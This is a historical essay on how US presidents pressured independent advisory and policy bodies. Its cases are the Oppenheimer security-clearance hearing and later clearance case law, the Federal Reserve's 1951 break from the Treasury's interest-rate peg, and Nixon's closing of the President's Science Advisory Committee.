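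A three-man board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former secretary of the army, chaired it, and sat with Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. The Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, ran the hearing as a prosecution, although the rules described an inquiry. He and the board had read the FBI's file beforehand. Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearance, so they could not see the file and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed classified matters. The FBI was also tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and passing on his conversations with his lawyers.

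Robb did the most damage with a wartime episode. In the winter of 1942–43 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told Oppenheimer that an acquaintance had a way of getting technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer testified that he called this terrible and that the conversation ended there. But, as Time pointed out, he said nothing to security officers until the following August. He then gave Colonel Boris Pash of military intelligence a more elaborate story without naming Chevalier. At the hearing he admitted that he had invented the story and, when asked why, said that he had been an idiot.

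On 27 May the board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. All three members considered him a loyal citizen. Gray and Morgan gave four reasons: his disregard for the security system, his susceptibility to influence, his conduct over the hydrogen bomb, and a lack of candour in his testimony. On the bomb, they held his lack of enthusiasm against him and thought that a concerted effort would have begun sooner if he had been enthusiastic, though they did not find that he had urged other scientists to refuse to work on it. Evans dissented, pointing out that the Commission had known most of the damaging information when it cleared Oppenheimer in 1947.

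When Nichols sent Oppenheimer the findings, he explained that the Commission would make the final decision on a recommendation from the general manager (Nichols, 1954, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). Nichols was the general manager, so the man who had signed the charges also advised the Commission on its decision. He made his recommendation in a memorandum that Oppenheimer's lawyers had no chance to answer, and he based his case on Oppenheimer's truthfulness, not on the hydrogen bomb.

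The Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer on 29 June, a day before his consultancy and clearance were due to expire. Its main opinion was based on his character and associations, citing the "fabrication of lies" he had told Pash and a "willful disregard" of security in his choice of friends. He had visited Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953. The majority wrote that he had been entitled to his opinion on the hydrogen bomb. Thomas Murray agreed with the result but also called him disloyal. Henry Smyth, who had voted against the bomb in 1949, dissented and found no sign in the record that Oppenheimer had given away a secret.

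In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the Commission's records and responsibilities, vacated the decision against Oppenheimer, who had died in 1967. She found that the Commission had violated its own regulations, and said that later evidence had exposed the bias of the process and further confirmed his loyalty.

### Disloyalty, candour and unwelcome advice

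The charge of disloyalty had almost no support. Borden had inferred it from a file, and Oppenheimer's lawyers declined to cross-examine him because he had given only his own conclusions. Gray agreed and said the board had "no evidence before it" of espionage. Drawing on Soviet intelligence files, John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev concluded in *Spies* (2009) that Oppenheimer never spied for the Soviet Union, though they also thought he had belonged to the Communist Party and hidden it.

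The case against Oppenheimer on candour was much stronger. During the war, while running the laboratory that was designing the atomic bomb, he lied to a counter-intelligence officer about an approach made on behalf of a foreign power. An official could reasonably have refused him a clearance for that alone, whatever his views on the hydrogen bomb. But the lie was by then more than ten years old. His superiors had learned of the Chevalier approach during the war, and the Commission had the information in 1947.

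The main changes since 1947 were in the advice he had given and the people it had angered. Borden and Strauss had both fought him over the hydrogen bomb. The charge letter listed his opposition to it, and two members of the board counted his lack of enthusiasm as a security risk. As his old colleague Isidor Rabi pointed out at the hearing, the administration could simply have stopped consulting him. That would have kept the secrets just as safe, since his contract was about to run out, without discrediting him with the other departments that still valued his opinion.

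The commissioners' claim that they did not judge Oppenheimer on his hydrogen bomb advice is somewhat credible, since their main opinion does not rely on it. Still, his opponents most likely reopened his file because of that advice and were able to win because he had lied.

### Department of the Navy v. Egan

Oppenheimer did not go to court. The Supreme Court's leading decision on clearances came 34 years later and concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a Trident nuclear submarine repair base in Bremerton, Washington. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of his convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, older gun convictions he had left off his application, and past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so the Navy dismissed him. Civil-service law let him appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The dispute was over whether the board could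 judge whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance, or could only confirm that the Navy had refused it and that the job required one.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), Justice Blackmun held for a five-to-three majority that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the refusal of a security clearance itself, partly because Congress had not included such refusals in its list of actions that employees could appeal. He also found the board's test unsuitable, because it asked whether the evidence more likely than not supported the agency, whereas clearance officials are supposed to refuse in cases of doubt.

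Blackmun also argued more broadly that, under the Constitution, the president's authority to control classified information and decide who may see it comes mainly from his role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". He wrote that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, a judgment that people with experience in protecting secrets should make.

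Lower courts have relied heavily on the constitutional passage. In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) objected that the case was about what Congress had intended, and that the president's authority depends on what Congress has enacted. A Yale Law Journal essay, *Security Clearance Decisions and Constitutional Rights*, also treats the case as fundamentally one of statutory interpretation.

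Judges have nonetheless rejected a series of claims. In 1999 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to hear a discrimination claim that depended on a clearance decision. Wynn (2022) started from Egan in upholding the dismissal of a similar suit in the Fourth Circuit. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit ruled against Dored Shiba, who said that the Department of Homeland Security had stalled his clearance in retaliation for a disability complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported that the judges called Egan a "nonjurisdictional limit", a kind of limit the government can generally forfeit by failing to raise it.

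The most important ruling for Washington is Katsas (2024), in *Lee v. Garland*. Jason Lee, an FBI intelligence officer, lost his clearance and then his job after failing three polygraph examinations. He claimed that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his protected speech. The D.C. Circuit had left open for years whether *Egan* also blocks constitutional claims, and Katsas conceded that the question was difficult. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court had warned against leaving people with no court to hear such claims. Katsas distinguished that case because it concerned a power that Congress had given to the director of central intelligence, while the Constitution gives the president control of secrets. He held that where Congress has not restricted that control, it is a political question outside the courts' competence.

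### Revocation by presidential order

Eisenhower's order at least led to written charges and a hearing. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the clearances of at least 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 campaign, NBC Connecticut reported that March. *Rescinding Security Clearances and Access to Classified Information from Specified Individuals* (Trump, 2025) then named 15 more people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton and two prosecutors who had brought cases against Trump. He gave the same reason for all 15, that their access was "no longer in the national interest".

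One of the 15, Mark Zaid, is a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and needs classified information to do it. He sued, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali restored his clearance while the case proceeds. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* explains how the judge distinguished Egan. He accepted that courts may not second-guess a prediction about national security, but held that they may review how the government revokes a clearance, and Zaid had received no individual process. Ali thought Zaid would probably succeed on his claims about free speech, due process and his clients' right to a lawyer of their choice. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Trump effort to yank whistleblower attorney's security clearance* (2025), he found that Zaid's work for clients adverse to the government was the "sole reason" for the revocation.

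The distinction between means and merits works well for the due-process claim. Egan had received notice, a chance to see the evidence, a written decision and an appeal, so the Supreme Court never had to consider a revocation with none of these protections. The distinction works less well for free speech, because a judge must examine why the president acted to decide that retaliation was the sole reason, and Lee's claims failed on that point.

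Trump's orders against law firms raised the same problem. In March 2025 the judge in WilmerHale's case left the clearance section in force, citing Lee, according to a Stanford Law Review symposium, *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*. Two months later he blocked the whole order. Judges also struck down the orders against three other firms.

The government appealed in all these cases. Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* describes a hearing largely about whether the courts had any role. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, stressed that an agency had begun the process in the earlier cases, but here the president had decided first and told the agencies to carry out his decision. Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*, reported that in May 2026 the government's lawyer in the law-firm appeal went as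 far as to say that a president could revoke a clearance because of a person's race, or because the person refused to pay a million-dollar bribe, and that no court could review it. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled by early October 2026. Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, reported that Paul Clement, a former solicitor general, could see the law-firm case reaching the Supreme Court.

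### A seat without a clearance

For-cause protection does not cover security clearances, so a president who cannot remove a board member may still be able to stop that member from reading classified evidence. The member would keep the title, salary and vote. The president would not have to state a cause or get a successor through the Senate, and the other members could still form a quorum. The effect depends on the board's work. A Federal Reserve governor could do most of the job without classified papers, but a member of a board that reviews secret weapons or surveillance could do almost none of it.

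Even a final victory for Zaid might not help such a member much. Ali's order protects only Zaid, and PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney* noted that agencies could still revoke his clearance through their normal process. A careful administration would use that process. Under the current executive order, officials must resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security. Few people with long careers in secret work have files that raise no doubt, and a lie Oppenheimer told in 1943 was enough for his opponents.

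Congress has more power here than the courts do, because Katsas left room for a statute that clearly restricts the president. In a brief supporting Zaid, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued that Congress's clearance laws already show that the president's power has limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statute may be a partial example, since it gives every commissioner full access to information relevant to the job. But it does not expressly preserve that access after the president revokes a clearance, and under Lee a judge would probably want explicit language from Congress.

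## The Federal Reserve's refusal in 1951

In January 1951, Truman told the Federal Open Market Committee that the country's defence depended on its holding down interest rates on government debt. The committee's members thought this policy was feeding inflation, and by early March an agreement with the Treasury had freed the Federal Reserve from it.

The independent body in this case was the Open Market Committee of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The committee consists of the seven governors on the Federal Reserve's Board and five presidents of regional reserve banks, and it decides when to buy and sell government securities. The president appoints the governors with the Senate's consent and may dismiss them only for cause. Unlike the General Advisory Committee, which could only make recommendations, the Open Market Committee could carry out its decisions.

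### The wartime promise

During the Second World War the Federal Reserve promised to keep the Treasury's borrowing costs low. According to FRASER's *Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord of 1951*, a timeline from the St. Louis reserve bank's archive, it committed to a rate of 3/8 per cent on Treasury bills, the government's short-term debt. It also capped the rate on long-term government bonds at 2½ per cent.

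The Federal Reserve kept bond yields from rising by buying bonds. A bond that pays $2.50 a year yields 2½ per cent to someone who buys it for $100, and more to someone who buys it for $97. The Federal Reserve therefore had to keep the price from falling, so it bought whatever bonds investors wanted to sell at the fixed price. It paid by creating new bank reserves, the balances that support bank lending, and banks could then lend several times that amount. Officials called the arrangement the peg.

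Inflation ran at 17.6 per cent and then 9.5 per cent in the two years after wartime price controls ended, according to *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord* by Hetzel and Leach. Leach had worked on the Board's staff during the dispute. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury agreed to let short-term rates rise somewhat, but nobody challenged the 2½ per cent ceiling. When the directors of the Philadelphia reserve bank asked for firmer action in 1947, the Board answered that the Treasury secretary would take the matter to the president, and the president to Congress, which would probably soon end the Federal Reserve's freedom of action. Most Federal Reserve officials also doubted they could do much about inflation without causing a slump.

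The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the peg much harder to defend. Shoppers and firms rushed to buy goods before shortages came, partly by borrowing from banks and selling government securities. Governor Marriner Eccles estimated that the Federal Reserve had bought $3.5 billion of these securities since May and that the money supply had grown by more than 8 per cent since the war began. From December 1950 to February 1951, consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 per cent.

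### Why Truman wanted the peg

Truman had bought Liberty Bonds in the First World War and watched them lose value. He thought it immoral to let the same happen to people who had lent to the government in the Second. He also believed that bankers, not supply and demand, set interest rates. His Treasury secretary, John Snyder, suspected New York bankers of trying to regain power they had lost under Roosevelt.

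Truman and Snyder based their security argument on the risk of a larger war. In late November 1950 a Chinese army of 300,000 drove back the American-led forces in Korea, and Treasury letters to the Federal Reserve mentioned a possible Soviet attack on the United States. If the fighting spread, the government would have to borrow heavily, and Truman and Snyder wanted to fix the interest rate in advance. They asked the Federal Reserve to promise publicly to hold rates for as long as the fighting in Korea lasted. Snyder thought the promise itself would stop investors from selling government securities, since they would no longer fear a loss. On 4 December Truman wrote to Thomas McCabe, the Federal Reserve's chairman, that letting the bottom drop out of government securities "is exactly what Mr. Stalin wants".

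The committee members could answer most of this from published statistics. Eccles pointed out that the government was not running a deficit, so the peg was financing private spending, not defence. When the Federal Reserve helped pay for rearmament in 1941, ten million people were unemployed and many factories were idle, but by 1951 industry was close to capacity. Small savers mostly held savings bonds, which the Treasury would redeem at a stated value whatever happened in the market. Inflation also raised the cost of the defence programme, as Truman himself had told Congress.

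The risk of a future war supported Truman's case for the peg better than economic conditions at the time did. Allan Sproul, president of the New York reserve bank and the most forceful critic of the peg, accepted in January that large deficits might one day make a peg necessary. He wanted to raise rates first, so that any such peg would hold them at a higher level.

### From August 1950 to the White House meeting

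The committee first defied the Treasury on 18 August 1950, by raising the rate on one-year debt from 1¼ to 1⅜ per cent. McCabe and Sproul told Snyder in person, and he was angry. With Truman's support, he immediately offered new notes at the old rate, expecting this to force the committee to back down. The Federal Reserve's traders bought the new notes at Snyder's price, so that his sale would not fail, and sold other short-term securities at lower prices, so market rates still rose.

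That autumn the administration had a draft executive order that would have required the president's approval for all the committee's purchases and sales. Truman never issued the order, which relied on a statute from the First World War.

On 17 January 1951 McCabe met Truman and Snyder. The next day Snyder announced in a speech in New York that McCabe had agreed to keep future borrowing within the 2½ per cent pattern. McCabe told his colleagues that he had made no such promise, and he had no power to make one for a committee of twelve. On 29 January the committee lowered its buying price for long-term bonds by 1/32 of a dollar per $100, a tiny cut but an open challenge.

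Snyder then asked Truman to call in the whole committee, which no president had done before. Before they left for the White House on 31 January, McCabe told the members that they could agree to the president's demand or resign. Sproul suggested asking Congress to decide. James Vardaman, a governor and an old friend of Truman's, said that at such a time the governors were no longer civilian officers, and that he would do whatever the president, as commander in chief, asked. Sproul replied that this would make the Federal Reserve a bureau of the Treasury, which Congress had not intended.

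Truman told the committee that the emergency was greater than any the country had faced, including the two world wars, and that the defence effort might fail if people lost confidence in government securities. He did not ask about particular rates, and said he did not want to discuss details. McCabe described the committee's duty to keep the economy stable and offered to keep talking with Snyder. Nobody promised to hold the peg. Afterwards the members asked one of the governors, Rudolph Evans, to write down what had happened, and Sproul checked the draft.

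### Two accounts of one meeting

The next morning Truman's press secretary announced that the Federal Reserve had "pledged its support" to keep government securities stable for as long as the emergency lasted. The Treasury added that prices would stay at present levels. Then Truman (1951) wrote to McCabe, thanking the committee for an assurance that the market would be "stabilized and maintained at present levels". McCabe hoped to persuade him privately to withdraw the letter, but the White House released it on 2 February.

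Eccles had been chairman until 1948, when Truman declined to reappoint him and gave no reason. He stayed on the Board because his separate term as a governor ran until 1958. He had already told two reporters, on condition that they not name him, that the committee had made no commitment. He then gave newspapers Evans's memorandum without consulting his colleagues, and the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Washington Evening Star* printed it on Sunday 4 February.

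Truman may have heard what he expected to hear. The Board had assured Snyder in October that its actions would not affect the 2½ per cent rate, and in December McCabe had promised Truman full support for a Treasury sale. The political scientist Sarah Binder, in Marketplace's *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern* (2022), says Eccles showed that the White House and Truman had lied, which may therefore be too simple. Vardaman, Truman's closest ally on the committee, complained in *Statement by Governor James K. Vardaman, Jr* (1951) that the committee had let the president leave with a false impression, but he conceded that the memorandum contradicting Truman was correct in its essential details.

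The Federal Open Market Committee (1951) minutes for 6 to 8 February record how members responded after Eccles released the memorandum. Each member from outside Washington called it accurate. Eccles did not apologize and said he would do the same again. Sproul disliked leaks and was furious that somebody had told a columnist how individual members voted, but he was glad that Eccles had acted. He thought the release had restored the committee's standing with the public and the financial world, at least for the time being. McCabe reported that most of the financial press seemed to support the committee, along with the American Farm Bureau Federation and the Committee for Economic Development, a business group.

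The members voted eleven to one, with Vardaman opposed, to approve a letter telling Truman that he had not asked them to commit themselves to "this dangerous road". They did not publish it. On 8 February Truman told reporters that he understood most of the Board agreed with him.

### From the letter to the Accord

The Federal Reserve had less support in Congress than in the press. On 10 February Snyder, who was about to enter hospital for an eye operation, asked McCabe to make no major change until he returned. Within an hour three Democratic senators, Burnet Maybank, Willis Robertson and Joseph O'Mahoney, telephoned McCabe to support Snyder and urged McCabe to withdraw the letter to Truman. O'Mahoney also wrote that success in the conflict with Russia might depend on the Treasury and the Federal Reserve working together.

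The Federal Open Market Committee's (1951) minutes for 14 February record that its five-member executive committee unanimously refused to withdraw the letter. McCabe's reply to O'Mahoney reversed the Cold War argument by quoting John Maynard Keynes, who had attributed to Lenin the view that the best way to destroy capitalism was to debauch the currency.

The Federal Reserve then told the Treasury that, as of 19 February, it would no longer maintain the existing situation in the bond market. Sproul recalled that the Federal Reserve would act alone unless somebody at the Treasury could negotiate a prompt agreement. On 26 February Truman summoned McCabe, Sproul and other officials and asked them to study ways of restraining private credit while keeping the bond market stable. During the meeting the White House gave Truman's memorandum to the press. But William McChesney Martin, the assistant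 secretary whom Snyder had left in charge, was already working on terms with the Federal Reserve's staff.

Martin and the staff agreed on a gradual way out:

- The Treasury would take many long-term bonds off the market by exchanging them for a new 2¾ per cent bond that holders could not sell.
- Holders who needed cash could swap the new bond for a five-year note paying 1½ per cent and sell that.
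- The Federal Reserve would support the price of the notes during the exchange, but would spend no more than $200 million on them.
- It would keep the rate at which it lent to banks at 1¾ per cent until the end of 1951.

Snyder accepted the spending limit from his hospital bed, and Martin asked that nobody put it in writing. The committee ratified the agreement on 3 March. The two sides declared "full accord" in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Joint Announcement by the Secretary of the Treasury and the Chairman* (1951), which mentioned none of these terms.

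The Federal Reserve spent the $200 million in the first three days of the exchange and refused the Treasury's request for more. Bond prices fell from about 100¾ before the Accord to about 97 later in the year. Holders who sold lost money, but the decline was far smaller than the collapse Truman had feared.

### Why the board held

The Federal Reserve funds itself mainly with the interest from its own securities, so it does not depend on Congress for a yearly budget. This ruled out a threat to withhold its budget, though nobody seems to have considered one. Over three days in February the members discussed resignation, hearings, new legislation and a directive from the president, but never mentioned their budget. The Federal Reserve also had its own income in 1947, when it gave way.

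Legal power mattered more, because Truman needed the Federal Open Market Committee to keep buying bonds every day, and its members could stop without anyone's approval. In the hydrogen bomb decision, by contrast, the General Advisory Committee needed Truman to hold back. Truman could not lawfully dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors over policy, and he did not appoint the five bank presidents on the committee. McCabe asked whether the Defense Production Act of 1950, the main emergency statute of the Korean War, let the president direct the committee, and its lawyer, George Vest, thought it did not. But the members were not certain of their legal position. Eccles accepted that Truman could give them a directive, and said that Truman would then be responsible.

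The same powers had been available in 1947, so the law alone cannot explain the change. Prices were rising faster by 1951, and Eccles, who had long blamed government deficits for inflation, now told his colleagues that they were "almost solely responsible" for it. That made it much harder for them to wait for somebody else to act.

The committee could not count on a majority in Congress. Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat in the House, accused Eccles of sabotaging the Treasury, and the three senators who telephoned wanted the Federal Reserve to be quiet. Several members expected Congress to settle the question eventually. But Truman would also have needed Congress's support to change the law. Hetzel told Marketplace that after newspapers printed the committee's account, Treasury officials realised that Congress would no longer back them. McCabe's notes fit this, since he thought the senators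 were afraid of public hearings and of the letter becoming public.

Hetzel and Leach add that Truman was politically weak because of a lending scandal and then his dismissal of General MacArthur. The dismissal came in April, more than a month after the Accord, so it cannot explain why the Treasury settled in March, though it helps to explain why Truman did not reopen the quarrel when bond prices fell.

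The publication of the memorandum probably did the most to turn the dispute in the Federal Reserve's favor. Truman had announced that the committee agreed to keep interest rates low, and without a contradiction, any later rise would have looked like a broken promise during a war. Eccles could contradict him because nothing in the memorandum was classified. Participants customarily kept a White House meeting private until the president chose to speak, and McCabe had asked everyone to say nothing, but Eccles risked only his colleagues' anger and perhaps his seat. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb could not have released their report without risking prosecution, because it contained atomic secrets.

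Other boards could not expect the same result from publication alone. The memorandum was persuasive because several people had checked it within two days and even Vardaman accepted it. The Treasury also had debt to sell, and a public quarrel over interest rates made investors nervous, so delay hurt Snyder. Publication also required a member with little left to lose. Truman had already demoted Eccles, who had a resignation letter ready but put off sending it when the dispute reached the newspapers. McCabe, whose chairmanship was still at stake, had wanted to settle the matter privately.

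### A Treasury man as chairman

Immediately after the Accord, at Snyder's urging, Truman asked McCabe to resign. McCabe sent a bitter resignation letter, replaced it with a bland one when the White House asked, and insisted that his successor be acceptable to the Federal Reserve. On 15 March Truman chose Martin, the Treasury official who had negotiated the agreement. Many people on Wall Street and among the Board's staff thought his appointment had undone the Federal Reserve's victory.

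Martin turned out to support the Fed's independence. Federal Reserve History's *From WWII to the Treasury-Fed Accord* describes the outcome as a surprise to everyone. Years later Truman met him by chance on a street in New York, said "traitor" and walked on.

The Federal Reserve's separation from the Treasury was also gradual. Brookings' *What is the Treasury-Fed Accord of 1951 and why is it important* quotes the economist Edward Nelson, who describes transitional commitments not to raise short-term rates and to keep managing longer-term ones for the first few years. In practice the link lasted until 1953.

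The committee gradually won most of what it wanted on policy, but Truman got his way on personnel, and the committee's independence survived partly because he misjudged Martin. A more obedient chairman would still have had only one of twelve votes, and the president could not dismiss the governors at will, a protection at issue again in Trump v. Cook in 2026. But that chairman would have run the meetings, spoken for the committee and dealt with the Treasury. With a few more appointments, Truman might have got the Board to agree to what he had failed to get by announcing that it had agreed.

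## Nixon's abolition of his science advisers in 1973, and later closures

The President's Science Advisory Committee had none of the protections that helped the Federal Reserve resist Truman. Its members worked part-time, no statute had created it, and a president could govern without it. President Nixon closed it around the start of his second term, after several past and present members had publicly opposed two of his largest technical projects.

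### How scientists came into the White House

Truman had set up a small group of science advisers in the Office of Defense Mobilization in 1951 and met them only occasionally. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and most Americans concluded that Soviet missiles could now reach them. Eisenhower enlarged the group, moved it into the White House and made James Killian, the president of MIT, its chairman and his full-time science adviser.

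The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel describe the new committee in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). The committee had eighteen scientists and engineers, who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days a month. They also supervised panels that drew on several hundred other specialists. The committee's main job was to give the president and his budget officials a technical opinion that did not come from the agency asking for the money.

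In November 1957 the Army proposed turning its anti-aircraft missile into a defence against ballistic missiles, at a cost of $6.7 billion. After consulting Killian and the committee, Eisenhower refused on the grounds that the technology was inadequate. John Kennedy attacked that refusal in the 1960 campaign, but after he took office his own science advisers persuaded him that it had been right. *In War and Peace* (2002), a memoir by Guyford Stever, who directed the National Science Foundation under Nixon, also credits Eisenhower's advisers with better long-range missiles, early-warning systems and spy satellites, and with the idea of an arms control agency.

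Stever thinks the science advisers' influence had been declining long before Nixon. Under Eisenhower, hardly anyone else in the White House worked on national security. Under Kennedy, a much larger National Security Council staff took over that subject, while the science advisers took on environmental and food policy, where technical analysis settled fewer questions. In 1962 Kennedy gave his adviser a staff, the Office of Science and Technology. Congress funded the office and could question its director, even though he also advised the president confidentially.

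### The Safeguard missile defence

An anti-ballistic-missile system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. The scientists had long objected that an attacker could get through by adding warheads or sending decoys and other "penetration aids". The Pentagon was itself developing multiple warheads to defeat any Soviet system, and the advisers argued that the Soviet Union could do the same.

In 1967 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, brought every current and former presidential science adviser and Pentagon research director to meet President Johnson. All but one, the research director John Foster, advised against deploying a missile defense. Johnson was facing an election, and Nixon had promised to make the lack of a missile defense a campaign issue. That September McNamara announced a "light" system to defend against China. He cited the scientists' unanimous opposition to a heavy system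 against the Soviet Union but did not mention that all except Foster also opposed the light one.

On 14 March 1969 Nixon renamed essentially the same system Safeguard. He moved the missile sites away from the cities, where residents had objected to them, and made the system's main purpose protecting American Minuteman missiles from a Soviet first strike. A Senate subcommittee under Albert Gore of Tennessee had already begun hearings. Over two years it heard from Killian and three other former presidential science advisers, as well as Hans Bethe and Herbert York, and all of them opposed the system.

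Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, who had each chaired the committee's panel on strategic weapons, gave some of the plainest testimony in June 1970. Goldberger addressed Safeguard's two main purposes, protecting Minuteman missiles and defending against a Chinese attack. He said that if the Soviet Union had enough large and accurate missiles to threaten Minuteman, Safeguard would make no difference. The Chinese, he argued, would already know Safeguard's characteristics when they designed their missiles, so they could add decoys. They could also attack Hawaii, or deliver bombs to the West Coast by plane or ship. He called the deployment "spherically senseless", meaning senseless from every direction. Drell said that Safeguard did not answer the threats the Pentagon itself had described and was not worth its cost.

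Administration witnesses replied partly by naming scientists who, they implied, agreed with them. Primack and von Hippel traced several of these claims:

- David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, named the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky as someone he had consulted. Panofsky testified two days later that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He thought the deployment unwise.
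- The Pentagon listed the President's Science Advisory Committee among the groups it had consulted. It had done so three days after Nixon announced his decision.
- Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, supplied a list of eight outside scientists. Three of them testified in favour, including Edward Teller, but none tried to rebut the technical objections.
- Foster said in 1970 that a panel containing many opponents of Safeguard had found that it would "do the job". Goldberger and Drell had sat on that panel, and both wrote to Gore that it had taken no such position.

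The Pentagon had refused to show senators the panel's report, but released it a month after the two men testified. The panel had concluded that engineers could devise a more cost-effective defence of Minuteman than the next phase of Safeguard, and had reached no consensus on defence against China. It did not say that the equipment would fail, so Foster had some basis for his claim. He also reasonably told senators that scientists have no special competence in politics. Many of the witnesses opposed Safeguard partly because they feared an arms race, which was a political judgement.

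The administration applied its confidentiality rules unevenly. It put forward Gordon MacDonald as a witness. He was a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee who would endorse a very limited deployment. The administration asked his colleagues, nearly all of whom were opposed, to keep their views private. Congress still had enough technical testimony to debate the question in public without learning how the hardware worked. In 1969 the Senate approved the first two sites only because Vice President Agnew broke a tie.

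### The supersonic airliner and the Garwin report

The supersonic airliner was not a national-security matter. Kennedy had committed the government in 1963 to helping industry build one, mainly to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. He said the project might be stopped because of technical problems, poor economics, or sonic booms that the public would not accept. A supersonic plane produces a boom along its whole route, in a strip tens of miles wide. By 1969 the design had grown from 350,000 to 750,000 pounds, and the expected boom had grown with it.

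*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Primack and von Hippel's book, describes two reviews that Nixon ordered when he took office. Senior officials conducted one, and their working panels doubted that the plane could compete with ordinary jets and reported that a very high percentage of people would find its sonic boom intolerable. A panel of outside experts conducted the other under Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, and recommended that the government end the contracts and withdraw its support. On 23 September 1969 Nixon announced that he would go ahead with the plane because he wanted the country "to continue to lead the world in air transport". The White House tried to keep the papers from both reviews confidential.

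Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, had signed the majority's case against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 as a member of the General Advisory Committee. In March 1969 he advised the government not to subsidise the supersonic airliner. A year later he wrote that he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve the airliner's problems, and he told a congressman, "I am a soldier." DuBridge held a staff job and had to defend the president's decision or leave, whereas Garwin was a part-time member with a career elsewhere. After DuBridge mentioned the panel's report in public, congressional committees invited Garwin to testify. He told them that the government had repeatedly relaxed the specifications when Boeing failed to meet them, and that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise as fifty jumbo jets taking off together. The Senate voted down the funding in December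 1970, and the programme ended a few months later.

The report was still secret. The White House had refused to give it to Representative Henry Reuss, so two environmentalists, Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, sued under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. A trial judge dismissed the case because he considered the report a presidential document. In April 1971 the D.C. Circuit reversed the dismissal in *Soucie v. David*, in an opinion by Chief Judge Bazelon.

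Bazelon concluded that the Office of Science and Technology was an agency because it did more than advise the president. If it had only given advice, he wrote, it might have seemed part of the president's personal staff. But it had also inherited from the National Science Foundation the task of evaluating federal research programmes, a task Congress had created partly to inform itself. Garwin's report was therefore an agency record. The government could still withhold advice and opinions, but not facts, unless the facts were inseparable from the policy discussion. It could also claim that the report was secret in the interest of national defence. A judge might then need to read the report privately, Bazelon wrote, but could accept the claim without reading it if the government described the document well enough.

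The government did not test any of these exemptions. Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge, released the report on 17 August 1971. In a letter printed in Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971), he said that other reviews had recommended continuing the programme and that he wanted to dispel the impression of concealment. The trial judge then dismissed the case as moot. Congress had already stopped the airliner, so Soucie and Tupling had established a right for later plaintiffs but had not affected the vote.

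### The closure and the law of 1976

The committee learned that it was being abolished in the autumn of 1972, at a meeting called to discuss how it could improve its relations with the president. Stever arrived late and met Luis Alvarez, who had lobbied for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, coming out. "We've been fired," Alvarez told him. David resigned on 3 January 1973. Nine days later George Shultz, the treasury secretary, told Stever that the Office of Science and Technology would also close and that the National Science Foundation would take over many of its functions. At lunch the next day, Stever told Shultz and the budget director, Roy Ash, that the government still needed something like the committee. They replied that there would not be one.

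Nixon sent Congress *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* on 26 January. The plan abolished the Office of Science and Technology but did not mention the President's Science Advisory Committee, which he could end on his own authority. In his message he said he wanted a smaller Executive Office and that departments had built up enough expertise of their own. For advice on military technology he would rely mainly on the Defense Department. Congress did not object within the 60 days allowed, and one congressman told Stever that he guessed the president could organise his White House any way he wanted.

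Scientists were more upset, and they were not satisfied when Stever became science adviser that July while keeping his job at the foundation. The same month, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics began an inquiry that led to an interim report a year later. The National Academy of Sciences recommended a new White House council in June 1974. A May 1976 law repealed the transfer to the foundation and created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in the Executive Office of the President. Because the office is statutory, a president cannot abolish it by order, but Trump left it without a director for nearly two years from January 2017. There was no comparable committee of outside scientists until 1990, when the first President Bush created one, again only by executive order.

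### Why Nixon closed it

Three well-placed people link the closure to dissent. Stever writes that the public challenges on missile defence and the airliner were "certainly" an immediate reason, and that the White House detested the committee's name. David recalled in a later speech that academics had caused the administration considerable discomfort over the same two issues. The White House staff had also complained of leaks and wanted more advice from industry, and David was the first science adviser to come from industry. Vice President Rockefeller wrote to President Ford in March 1975 that the science office had stopped serving the president and "often became his critic" (White House, *Re-establishing a Science and Technology Advisory Apparatus*, 1975).

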